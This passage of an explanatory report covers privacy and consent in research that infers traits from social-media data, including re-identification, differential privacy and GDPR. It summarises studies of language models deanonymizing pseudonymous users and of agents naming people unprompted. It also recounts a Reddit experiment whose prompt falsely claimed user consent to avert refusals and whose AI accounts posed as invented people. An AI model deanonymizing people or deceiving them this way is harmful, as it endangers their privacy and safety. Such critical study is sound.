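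The rule can also link an account to the wrong person. If an account's owner isn't registered to vote but a namesake in the same city is, the rule attaches the namesake's address and party to the owner's tweets. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues checked the records of 792 panel members who had also given their usernames in a survey. Age and sex matched the survey answers very well, which suggests that most links were right, since namesakes often differ in age. Party and ethnicity matched less well, with large discrepancies for Hispanic and Asian users, probably because the data company had estimated these traits for many voters.

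The resulting file connects usernames to home locations, ethnicity and party, so a leak could do serious harm. The team kept it on computers with restricted access, left out private accounts and analysed the data only in aggregate. They published their code but not the data, citing a "substantial risk of re-identification", and will share the network only with researchers who sign an agreement. They had no way to obtain the matched users' consent, a problem the next section discusses.

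### Four people in a town of 20,000

Deleting names and usernames removes the easiest way to identify someone, but the remaining traits can do the same job. Suppose a record describes an adult in a town of 20,000 adults and gives four facts about them. The expected number of people who fit is the population multiplied by the share who have each trait:

- sex (50%): 10,000 people
- a narrow age band (8%): 800
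- an ethnic group (5%): 40
- follows a particular candidate (10%): 4

None of these facts is unusual by itself, but together they fit only about four people, and a neighbour or colleague could probably tell which one it was.

The multiplication assumes that the traits are independent, which they rarely are. If the candidate is popular with that ethnic group and 30% of its members follow them, 12 people fit the record. If only one in 40 does, one person fits. People who differ from others like them are therefore the easiest to find, and they may also have the most to lose if identified.

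In this example, location narrows the search the most. The same four traits would fit about 52,000 of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. A dataset with the names removed still contains one of the most revealing fields if it includes each person's town.

Follows can be even more revealing. An account that one adult in 1,000 follows, such as a parish church or a local band, would have about 20 followers in the town. Someone who follows two such accounts is almost certainly the only person in the town who does, unless the accounts attract the same people. Most users follow far more than two accounts.

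Errors in inferred traits offer some protection. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the model got sex, ethnicity and age band all right for only about half the users. Anyone using those labels to search for the other half would be looking among the wrong people. But the same errors could lead someone to blame a stranger for another person's posts.

Researchers have long known that a few details can be enough to single out a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population, and research on mobile-phone records in which four places and times were enough to identify 95% of people.

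### Two datasets without names

In September 2008, researchers from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released a dataset called "Tastes, Ties, and Time". It contained the Facebook profiles of almost an entire first-year class at an unnamed American university, combined with the university's housing records. The researchers had removed names and identification numbers and held back the students' cultural tastes, which they thought could identify individuals. They also required anyone using the data to agree not to re-identify students.

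Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, recounts how he identified the university the data came from within days, without opening the dataset. The dataset's public codebook gave the class size and listed the students' majors. The class size and the research team's public remarks narrowed the possibilities to seven private colleges in New England, and only Harvard offered that set of majors.

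Zimmer did not try to identify any of the students. But the codebook also showed that the class contained one Albanian, two Armenians and three Bulgarians. Once the university was known, anyone who had met the Albanian student could have looked for that student's record, which might include political views and friendships. The team's principal investigator, Jason Kaufman, replied that an intruder could find almost all of this on Facebook itself. That was true at the time for someone with the right access. But the housing records were not on Facebook, and a dataset keeps information that a student may later delete. The team suspended access within a week of Zimmer's discovery. The dataset is no longer available, according to *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*.

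Four days after the release, Fred Stutzman, a doctoral student, had warned that a network of friends is like a fingerprint. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, tested that idea on a large scale. They compared a network of 224,000 Twitter users, with names removed, with the public contact network of the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their algorithm started from 150 people whose accounts on both sites were already known and looked for others with matching connections. Each new match made further ones easier to find. The algorithm used only information about who was connected to whom.

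The algorithm's results could be checked for about 27,000 people. With well-connected users given more weight, it identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and made no match for the other 57%. About 28% of the matches it made were therefore wrong. The abstract gives a 12% error rate, which is a share of everyone who could be checked, including people with no match. Of the wrong matches, 41% were near misses that pointed to someone directly connected to the right person.

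Replacing each username with a random number does little to protect a published follow graph, because the pattern of follows remains. When Narayanan and Shmatikov also distorted the connections, they identified fewer people but could still identify people on a large scale.

### What language models have changed

Earlier methods needed structured data, such as film ratings or lists of connections. Ordinary posts were harder to use, and pseudonymous users were usually protected by the hours an investigator would need to trace them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models had removed that protection. Their models summarised what a person had revealed in posts, searched for people who fitted, and either proposed a match or declined to answer.

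Testing this on people who want to stay anonymous would have meant exposing them. The team mostly used people who had publicly linked two of their own accounts and removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. They also divided single Reddit users' histories in two and asked whether the models could tell that both halves belonged to the same person. The table gives recall (here, the share of people matched correctly) and precision (the share of proposed matches that were right):

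| Test | People sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, searching the open web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Scientists in partly redacted interviews, searching the open web | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles, among 89,000 Hacker News users | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users, before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | about 33% | 99% |
| Reddit users, across film communities | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

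An older matching method, adapted for comparison, reached a recall of only 0.1% in the LinkedIn test.

The interviews are the most realistic case, because the company that released them had redacted them to protect the participants. The models named 11 of the 33 scientists. The team judged nine of those names to be right but had no official answers to check against, so this figure is less certain than the others.

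Each open-web search cost between $1 and $4. At that price, almost anyone could afford to search for one person, such as a former partner or an anonymous critic, and a government or company could search for a million people for $1 million to $4 million.

People who write more are at greater risk. In the film communities, at 90% precision, the models found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their history and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A larger pool of candidates made people only slightly harder to find. In the LinkedIn test, also at 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

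These figures probably overstate the risk to a careful user. Someone who links a pseudonymous account to LinkedIn may not have been trying to hide, and two halves of one Reddit history are more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps apart.

The tests in the table also assumed that each person had a match to be found. Many pseudonymous users may have none among the candidates, and precision then falls, just as a classifier's errors swamp its correct labels when a group is rare:

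precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, R is recall, W is the share of people with a match whom the models match to the wrong person, and F is the share of people without a match for whom the models propose one.

Lermen and colleagues report that recall stays at about 9%, with 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, but they tested too few profiles to support that figure. Among a million people, 100 would have a match and the models would find nine of them. At 90% precision, the models could give a wrong name for only one of the other 999,900. The team tested about 5,000 profiles without a match, so even if the models made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000. That would mean about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones. The models are therefore more dangerous when someone already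 has good reason to think that the person is among the candidates, as a reader of a dataset about one university or town would.

A researcher who asks an AI agent to summarise supposedly anonymous records could also be given a person's name without asking for it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents scattered clues. The agents sometimes linked the clues to a real person during an unrelated task, and did so more often when asked to. On the sparsest version of the Netflix film-rating data, a standard test, the agents identified 79% of people, compared with 56% for an older matching method.

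### Quoted posts

Papers often quote posts without the username, but searching for the quoted words can still identify the writer. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) reviewed health studies from 2015 and 2016 that analysed the content of tweets. Of these articles, 72% quoted at least one tweet, and searching for the quoted words led to the writer 84% of the time. Usernames appeared in 21% of the articles, presumably alongside a quotation in some cases.

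Researchers have continued to quote posts word for word. Of 108 qualitative studies in a later review, *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, 52 did so, and only 17 of those described any steps to hide the writers' identities.

The usual advice is to paraphrase posts, which defeats a search for the exact words but may not stop a language model from identifying the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single Reddit comment and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username for 31% of the comments. It was right 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, and 2% of the time for people who had not posted there.

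The comments were newer than the model's training data, so it could not have memorised them. It apparently recognised the writers from what it had learned of their earlier posts. An older Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, identified 17% of the writers. When another model rewrote the comments to disguise their style, that share fell only to 10%, because the subject matter still revealed who wrote them.

Although a username is not a legal name, it leads to everything else the person has posted under it. The models in Lermen and colleagues' tests worked from those posts. Deleting old posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Occasional users are much safer for now, but that may change, since Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified nearly twice as many comments.

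Researchers can also reveal a writer's identity through the details they publish with a quotation. *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* describes a dispute from the 1990s about a study of a sexual abuse forum. The researchers had changed the participants' names but printed the name of the forum and the date and time of each post.

### Faces and places in photographs

A profile picture can identify someone even if the account has no name. The face-recognition networks described earlier turn two photographs of the same person into similar lists of numbers. A face search compares the list for one picture with the lists for millions of others, some of which have names attached. Some companies sell such searches to the police and others to the public. People who use a pseudonym but show their face may therefore be identifiable through a photograph that somebody else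 put on an employer's website.

Searching more photographs finds more people but also produces more false matches. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 100 million photographs will return about 100 strangers. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that people who appear together in photographs are often connected online, so a follow graph can help to decide which match is right.

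Replacing the pictures in a dataset with embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from them, does not by itself make the dataset anonymous. People can't interpret the numbers, but anyone with the same network can compute the embedding of a named person's photograph and compare it with those in the dataset.

The background of a picture can also show where someone was. Photographs often contain hidden GPS coordinates, which careful users and many platforms remove. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), written with university researchers, warns that AI models can now infer the location from what is visible in the picture. The campaign group lists covert surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) among the risks, but says much remains uncertain about how the models reach their answers. In the example of the town, knowing the location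 reduced the number of possible people from about 52,000 to four. A researcher who removes the location field but releases the pictures may still reveal the location.

### Protecting released data

Many researchers share only the ID numbers of the posts they studied, which others use to retrieve the posts from the platform. This respects people who later delete a post, because its ID then stops working. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* notes that deleting a post may amount to withdrawing consent, and suggests checking that quoted posts still exist before publication. But the ID of a post that is still online leads to its author. If the file also contains inferred labels, it is in effect a public list of users by ethnicity or party.

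Publishing only totals is much safer, provided the groups are large. *Ethical and legal considerations in social media research for health technology assessment* gives the example of rare diseases, where a few patients may have unique combinations of characteristics. A common rule, k-anonymity, requires every combination of identifying traits in a table to be shared by at least k people. It doesn't protect those people if they all have the same sensitive trait. If a table shows that all four people of one age and ethnicity in a town support the same party, readers learn each person's politics without having to tell them apart. Comparing two tables that are safe separately can also reveal private information. If one reports 41 followers of a candidate and another reports 40 after leaving out one village, a reader knows that the village has one follower.

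Differential privacy guards against such subtraction by adding random noise to the results. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The published result is then almost equally likely whether or not a given person is in the data. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including someone can make any result at most about 11% more likely. To achieve this for a simple count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. This noise makes a count of four useless, which protects the four people, but hardly changes a count of 40,000.

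This protection makes the data less useful for research. Each further table reveals a little more, so the researcher has to add more noise or stop publishing. Noise in an explanatory variable also makes the relationships that other researchers find look weaker, as random classification errors do, unless they correct for it. Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* describes a large release of Facebook data protected in this way. The organisation, which arranges academic access to company data, accepted differential privacy partly to satisfy Facebook's interpretation of privacy law.

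Lermen and colleagues note that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases, not free text. Language models can remove identifying details from posts, but enough clues often remain for other models to use. AI companies could train their models to refuse requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined person, because each step, such as summarising a profile or ranking candidates, looks harmless by itself.

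Raw posts, pictures and follow graphs are therefore safest if they stay under the control of the people who collected them, as the voter-matched panel does. Desai and colleagues similarly restricted access to 15,136 confidential peer reviews to one team member, who had helped run the conference. He sent the models the text without names and scored the answers on his own computer.

Restricting access relies on everyone with access following the rules, and it makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. A team can reduce the second problem by publishing its code and letting other researchers run their analyses on the protected computers, with someone checking the results for groups small enough to identify people before releasing them.

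## Consent and harm

Locking up a dataset protects the people in it from outsiders, but it doesn't settle whether researchers should have inferred those people's ethnicity or politics without asking. Few of the users in the studies described so far gave permission. Researchers usually defend this with an argument that has four premises:

- The data are public.
- Observing public behaviour is not an intervention.
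- The risk to each user is minimal.
- Asking millions of people is impracticable.

An ethics review board that accepts all four will often waive consent. US federal rules allow a waiver when, among other conditions, a study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead if the researchers had to get consent. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of ordinary daily life.

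Alizadeh and colleagues tested browsing models by profiling the accounts of survey respondents who had volunteered their usernames. The team describes no attempt to ask the respondents about this new use. Its ethics statement notes that the protocol for the original dataset had waived consent because the accounts were public and the risk was minimal. It also cites the American Political Science Association (APSA) for the view that observing public behaviour, such as posting tweets, usually needs no consent. The team never contacted the users or changed what they saw.

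Alizadeh and colleagues also argue that their estimates added no information, since the respondents had already reported their age, sex, class and politics. That is a good defence of the test, but not of profiling people who have reported nothing, which the test is meant to make possible. One co-author, who already held the usernames, ran the models and gave the others only scrambled usernames. The real usernames still had to go to OpenAI, whose models made the inferences.

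Finally, they argue that X's terms let the company train its own model, Grok, on public posts, so these accounts had already served as training data. Another use may therefore add little risk, but none of this means that the users agreed to either one.

### Public to whom?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known reply to the claim that public data are free to use. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that privacy depends on the norms of the setting where people share information, not on whether the information is secret. Whether passing it on respects those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. A change in any one of these can break the norms, even if all the information was already visible.

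Suppose a woman in a small town follows her mosque, a city councillor and a support group for divorced parents. She knows that her neighbours can see the list and that some may look. A researcher's program then copies it along with 500,000 others and stores an estimate of her ethnicity and politics. The researcher now has her list through bulk copying, rather than by looking at it as a neighbour might, and has added inferred traits she did not list.

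Nissenbaum treats a departure from existing norms as a reason for scrutiny, but accepts that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one. A study of whether a platform hides posts by black users might be justified on these grounds. The theory is harder to apply to a platform without settled norms. A journalist with 100,000 followers and a teenager with 40 may both have public accounts on X, but they probably expect quite different things.

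Some online communities have written rules for researchers. The Reddit forum r/schizophrenia required them to get its moderators' approval, but a British-based team collected posts there without asking. The team, which was studying how people experience the diagnosis, anonymised the posts, obtained ethical approval and published in June 2024. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that members objected and the researchers retracted the paper. A moderator explained that speaking even semi-anonymously is hard for someone with paranoia, so the intrusion was "particularly violating".

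The moderators later polled members, who kept the approval rule, and then added a tag that let anyone opt out of research. Nobody used the tag, so the moderators removed it. Perhaps few members objected individually, or perhaps they thought the approval rule already protected them. Moderators are imperfect representatives, because they can refuse a study that members would welcome or approve one that members would hate. But researchers can ask them for permission, which partly answers the claim that consent is impracticable.

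### Traits the user never published

A user who posts a public profile picture has not posted the label "Hispanic" that software derives from it. Researchers can reply that people draw such conclusions about each other all the time without asking permission, as when they notice that a stranger is a woman.

The argument that this information is already public works well for sex inferred from a clear portrait, because the label records what most visitors to the profile would notice. It works less well for politics inferred from 200 follows, which few visitors would take the time to work out. It is weakest when the user has disclosed nothing and the inference comes from their friends. A rough test is whether an ordinary visitor would reach the same conclusion without special tools. If not, the inference creates new information rather than recording what visitors can already see.

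A wrong label is a different problem because it is a false claim about someone. If a file linking the label to a username leaks, an employer or a harasser could believe it and treat that person accordingly.

### Risks to many people at once

Under the minimal-risk standard, review boards assess the risk to each person separately. Suppose a study stores labels for a million users, the file has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, and a leak would lead to serious harassment of one user in 1,000. Each user's risk is then one in ten million, which any board would call minimal. But the study as a whole has a one in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000 people to be harassed. The harm is also likely to fall unevenly. A leaked estimate of someone's politics matters little to most Americans but a great deal to an exile whose relatives still live under the government she criticises.

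Research can also harm people who are not in the dataset. Suppose a study reports that accounts labelled Hispanic share more false claims about vaccines. Other people may then trust a Hispanic woman less, even if she has never had an account on that platform. She could not have prevented this by refusing consent, because the study did not include her. The finding may also be false if the classifier mostly recognises Hispanic people with Spanish surnames, or if its errors are related to what people post.

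Boards in the United States mostly don't consider such harm. Under the federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among its risks. A board can therefore correctly approve the vaccine study as minimal risk, so the researchers themselves have to consider the effect on the group.

The objection from group harm can also rule out too much research. Almost any finding about a group can be used against it, including evidence that others discriminate against it, and no one person can consent for all Hispanic Americans. It is more reasonable for researchers to withhold results for groups on which the classifier performs badly, and to ask members of the group being studied to comment on the categories and the wording.

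### When asking is impracticable

A research team cannot talk individually with a million users. If it messaged them all and 14% answered, as in the survey of academics by Lockhart and colleagues, it would have 140,000 self-selected participants and would have annoyed many of the other users.

However, a study may not need a million users. In the worked example of a classifier with known error rates, a million automatic labels added only about as much precision as checking 500 more people. A few thousand consenting users might give nearly as good an estimate of one group's share of a platform, although volunteers differ from other users. A panel of that size would be too small for studying what a small minority posted about a single event. Whether asking for consent is impracticable therefore depends on the research question, and researchers who cite scale should explain why they need it.

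The APSA's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* (2020), which Alizadeh and colleagues cite, expects political scientists generally to seek consent from people "directly engaged" by the research, especially if the risk is more than minimal or those people might plausibly say no. A likely refusal is therefore a reason to ask, though researchers sometimes call consent impracticable when they mean that people would refuse. Studies that only read public posts may not count as directly engaging people. The principles also tell researchers not to leave ethical judgement to a review board, and to justify in print any departure from the guidance.

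The Association of Internet Researchers avoids a single yes-or-no rule in its current guidelines, version 3.0. According to Retraction Watch's summary, the association acknowledges how difficult consent can be and asks researchers to reduce harm when they choose their questions and when they process, store, aggregate and publish sensitive data. Researchers who can't ask everyone for consent can still ask the few people they want to quote.

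Many studies never go before a review board. Research from 2021, cited by Retraction Watch, found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned a review board or anything similar.

### What users think

In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers might study their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers varied with the subject of the study, who was conducting it and how the results would be published. The sample was small and not representative, and respondents were asked about the use of their tweets but not about inferring traits from them.

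For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), Pew Research Center asked 963 American adults with Facebook accounts to open the page where the company listed the interests and traits it had assigned to them. Of these users, 74% had not known that the list existed, and 51% were uncomfortable with it. Facebook had given about half of them a political label, and 27% of those labelled said it was inaccurate. It had assigned 21% an "affinity" with a racial or ethnic group, but only 57% of these people considered themselves members of that group.

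The most recent evidence comes from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026). Their app, Priva-See, asked 465 American adults for access to their contacts, calendar, location and photos. It sent some of these data, including only ten photos per person, to two open language models from Meta. The models inferred sensitive facts about each user and selected five to show them, with the reasoning for each. In one case, a model inferred from how the neighbourhood had voted that a user probably leaned Democratic. In another, a model took a photo of an Afro comb with a black fist as a sign of a connection to African American culture.

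Users rated 48.8% of the inferences they saw as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. The system showed only the inferences it selected as most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct, so these rates don't apply to everything the models inferred. Only 2.4% of the inferences shown concerned politics and 9.1% demographic traits, so the study gives no reliable accuracy figure for either.

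In a study by Radway and colleagues, participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The researchers had expected that people might find accurate inferences creepy and wrong ones reassuring. Some accurate inferences were about things everybody knew, such as a person's job, which probably explains part of the gap in comfort. In 65% of the cases where an accurate inference made someone uncomfortable, the reason was that the subject was private.

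At the end of the study, 52% of participants said they would change how they give apps access to their data, and 28% said they would not. The 52% is easy to over-interpret. Only 14% mentioned a better understanding of what software could infer, while 21.5% said they better understood what data the permissions covered. Participants had also just received repeated privacy warnings from the people asking the question, and the study did not check what they did later. About half of those eligible never took part, perhaps including those who care most about privacy.

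Phone data are private, so these figures don't apply directly to public profiles. They do show that someone can agree to share a photo without realising what a model might infer from it. Users who leave their accounts public may not realise this either.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used inferred traits to try to change the minds of Reddit users without telling them. They did this on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' accounts posted replies written by language models, though the forum banned undisclosed AI comments.

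In their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers say they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the "community aligned" condition, a model trained on replies that had earned deltas wrote the response. In the personalised condition, another model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models writing the replies used this profile. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, a model chose the best one, and an account posted it after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

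404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling instructions. The model had to look for clues such as slang, cultural references and the forums a user visited, then choose from lists that included "unknown". The instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably added this so that the model would not refuse.

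The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. In 42.9%, the writer claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and 46.1% referred to somebody else's. The second figure reveals little about profiling, because it includes comments about teenagers in general and the archive doesn't show which comments came from the personalised condition.

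The results make the profiling look even worse. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were not later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, community-aligned ones 9%, and ordinary human comments 3%. Tailoring replies to the poster's inferred traits therefore added about one percentage point, far less than the margin of error. The most intrusive part of the study brought no measurable benefit, though the researchers could not have known this beforehand.

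The headline rates also call for caution. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The comment total probably includes follow-up comments and replies to posts that were later deleted.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The university told Retraction Watch for *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers broke the rules and still wrote in their summary that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also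 complained that the researchers had added personalisation without going back for another review. If so, the committee may never have assessed the part that inferred people's ethnicity and politics.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting the data, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first argued that the risks were minimal and that stopping publication would be disproportionate. Fiesler, whose survey had asked Twitter users about research, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal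 level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that the subject mattered greatly to society, that people on the forum had asked for counterarguments, and that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible. The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told The Washington Post (2025) that high social value can sometimes justify deception, but that informed consent shows respect for people and supports their autonomy. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which deceives nobody but can't show how people react in a live debate.

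The case does not discredit research that only reads public posts. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but would not accept "actively manipulating" members instead of observing them. Still, the case shows how easily observation becomes intervention. The profiling instructions would have worked equally well in a study of who uses the forum, and only in the next step were the labels used to persuade members.

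The faculty's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The University of Zurich's guidance, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), requires researchers who collect data covertly to obtain participants' written consent afterwards, but contains no rule about online communities. It also doesn't specify whether copying public profiles counts as covert collection. If it does, a study of a million users could not comply.

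The episode may also harm other researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) calls the experiment unethical and warns that companies use such failures as an excuse to restrict research that serves the public.

### Volunteers and the people they are connected to

Data donation solves part of the consent problem, because donors choose to take part. But social-media records usually include information about other people who may not have agreed, such as those whose posts appear in a donated feed or whose names appear in a donated contact list.

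In their French study of X's recommender, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed roughly 38 people who had not volunteered for each person who had. The volunteers received a personal analysis of their feed in return, and could leave the study by removing the browser extension or later ask the researchers to delete their data. Non-volunteers who didn't know about the study could not ask to leave it.

The study tested whether X profiles people's politics without consent, but it also inferred some users' politics without their consent. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the researchers could not have measured what X's system had learned without an independent estimate to compare it with. They published correlations, not a list of names, and many of the users were prominent. Still, the volunteers' consent covers only the volunteers, and including everyone else has to be justified on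 the same premises as any other study of public accounts.

Priva-See raised the same issue with private data. About 24% of its inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them", and some were about a child's illness or a relative's pregnancy, though only the participants had agreed to this, not their families.

Researchers can limit the problem by collecting less. If a study needs only the percentage of a donor's follows who are politicians, a program on the donor's device can calculate that percentage and send nothing else. The donor's friends then never enter the dataset. This would not have worked for the French study, which required a record of exactly whom X had recommended.

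### Documented misuse and conjecture

The best-documented political case also began with volunteers. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz app that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that it might have affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which used them to build profiles of American voters. Nobody has shown that the profiles changed an election result.

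Campaigns have also used ethnicity and predicted behaviour to decide whom to discourage. In 2020 Channel 4 News obtained a database from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign that covered almost 200 million Americans. The database listed 3.5 million black voters under "Deterrence", a category for people the campaign hoped would not vote. The campaign denied trying to suppress votes. The data came largely from voter files and commercial sources, so the case is evidence of the targeting but not of the use of profile pictures or follow graphs.

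Inferred ethnicity has also created opportunities for discrimination. ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users with particular "ethnic affinities", which the company inferred from their activity. ProPublica itself bought a housing advertisement that excluded users this way. In the same year, Google removed Coincidence Detector, a browser extension that used only a list of names to put triple parentheses around the names of people its makers believed to be Jewish. The marks helped antisemites find targets.

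Documented cases of surveillance mostly involve identifying or locating people. In marketing material obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union, the monitoring company Geofeedia said that Baltimore police ran social-media photos through face recognition during the 2015 protests to find people with outstanding warrants. Radway and colleagues describe the data broker Gravy Analytics, which US regulators sanctioned in 2024 for collecting and selling location data without consent. The data came from about a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship, from which a buyer could guess someone's health or religion. Hackers stole terabytes of the company's data in 2025.

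Other warnings are still conjecture. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that influence operations run by governments could use browsing models to profile targets cheaply, but give no example of one that has. Radway and colleagues built Priva-See to resemble what they think advertising companies would do, but don't show that any company does it. Both scenarios are plausible, since the tools are cheap and the motives obvious. But the Zurich figures are a reason not to assume that profiling makes persuasion much more effective. The danger may be greater where an attacker needs only a list of people, as with the browser extension, rather than a more persuasive argument.

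### What refusing to infer would cost

Facebook did not tell outside researchers the race of the people who saw its advertisements. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues instead used voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They bought job advertisements aimed at a broad audience and let Facebook choose who in it saw them. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs went to an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while those for jobs with taxi companies went to one that was 75% black. None of the voters had agreed to take part. If the researchers had needed each voter's permission, Facebook could have gone on sorting job advertisements by race without anyone outside the company being able to prove it.

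A company can also study discrimination on its own platform while giving people a choice. In 2020, Airbnb began studying whether US hosts treated guests differently by race. An outside partner judged the race suggested by each guest's first name and profile photo, which is the right measure because hosts react to what they see. Airbnb announced the project, let users opt out, and separated the labels from their accounts. In 2021, guests perceived as white booked successfully 94.1% of the time, and guests perceived as black 91.4%.

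Researchers could not have detected a gap of 2.7 points without labels. An opt-out takes much less work than asking everyone, but it is weaker than consent because most people never read announcements offering one. An academic team cannot notify every user of somebody else's platform, but it can publish its plans, consult the moderators, if there are any, and provide an address for people who want to be left out.

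The two audits had strong grounds for inferring or looking up race without individual consent, because they tested for a specific harm to the people being labelled, used the kind of label the question required, and published only totals. The same justification doesn't apply to a study that labels half a million users by ethnicity to compare their favourite hashtags. Researchers doing such a study would have to show that the findings are useful to the people they describe, or that the risk is as small as the researchers claim.

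## Law and platform rules

Suppose a state university in Germany and a private university in Illinois want to know whether X shows posts by ethnic-minority users to fewer people. They copy the profiles of a million public accounts, half in the EU and half in the US. They infer ethnicity from profile pictures and politics from follows, and match some of the US accounts to voter records.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations established in the EU wherever their subjects live, so the German university must follow it for the American users too. It also applies to organisations elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so it probably covers the Illinois team's work on the European half.

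### When a guess becomes special category data

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits the processing of "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions" and a few other traits, such as health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a study that inferred only those two would need an ordinary legal basis but no exception.

The list of accounts a person follows does not state their politics, so its legal status depends largely on how courts interpret the word "revealing". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted it broadly in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an official website published the declarations, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual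 orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" (quoted by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran), and the Court held that this was enough.

Two later rulings went further. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the medicines were for the buyer.

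The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, relies on these cases in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026). The draft's definition of special category data includes "sensitive information inferred from the data processed". The study's ethnicity and politics labels would therefore fall under Article 9 as soon as the software produced them. Article 9 also covers wrong labels, so a classifier's error rate doesn't exempt a team from the rule.

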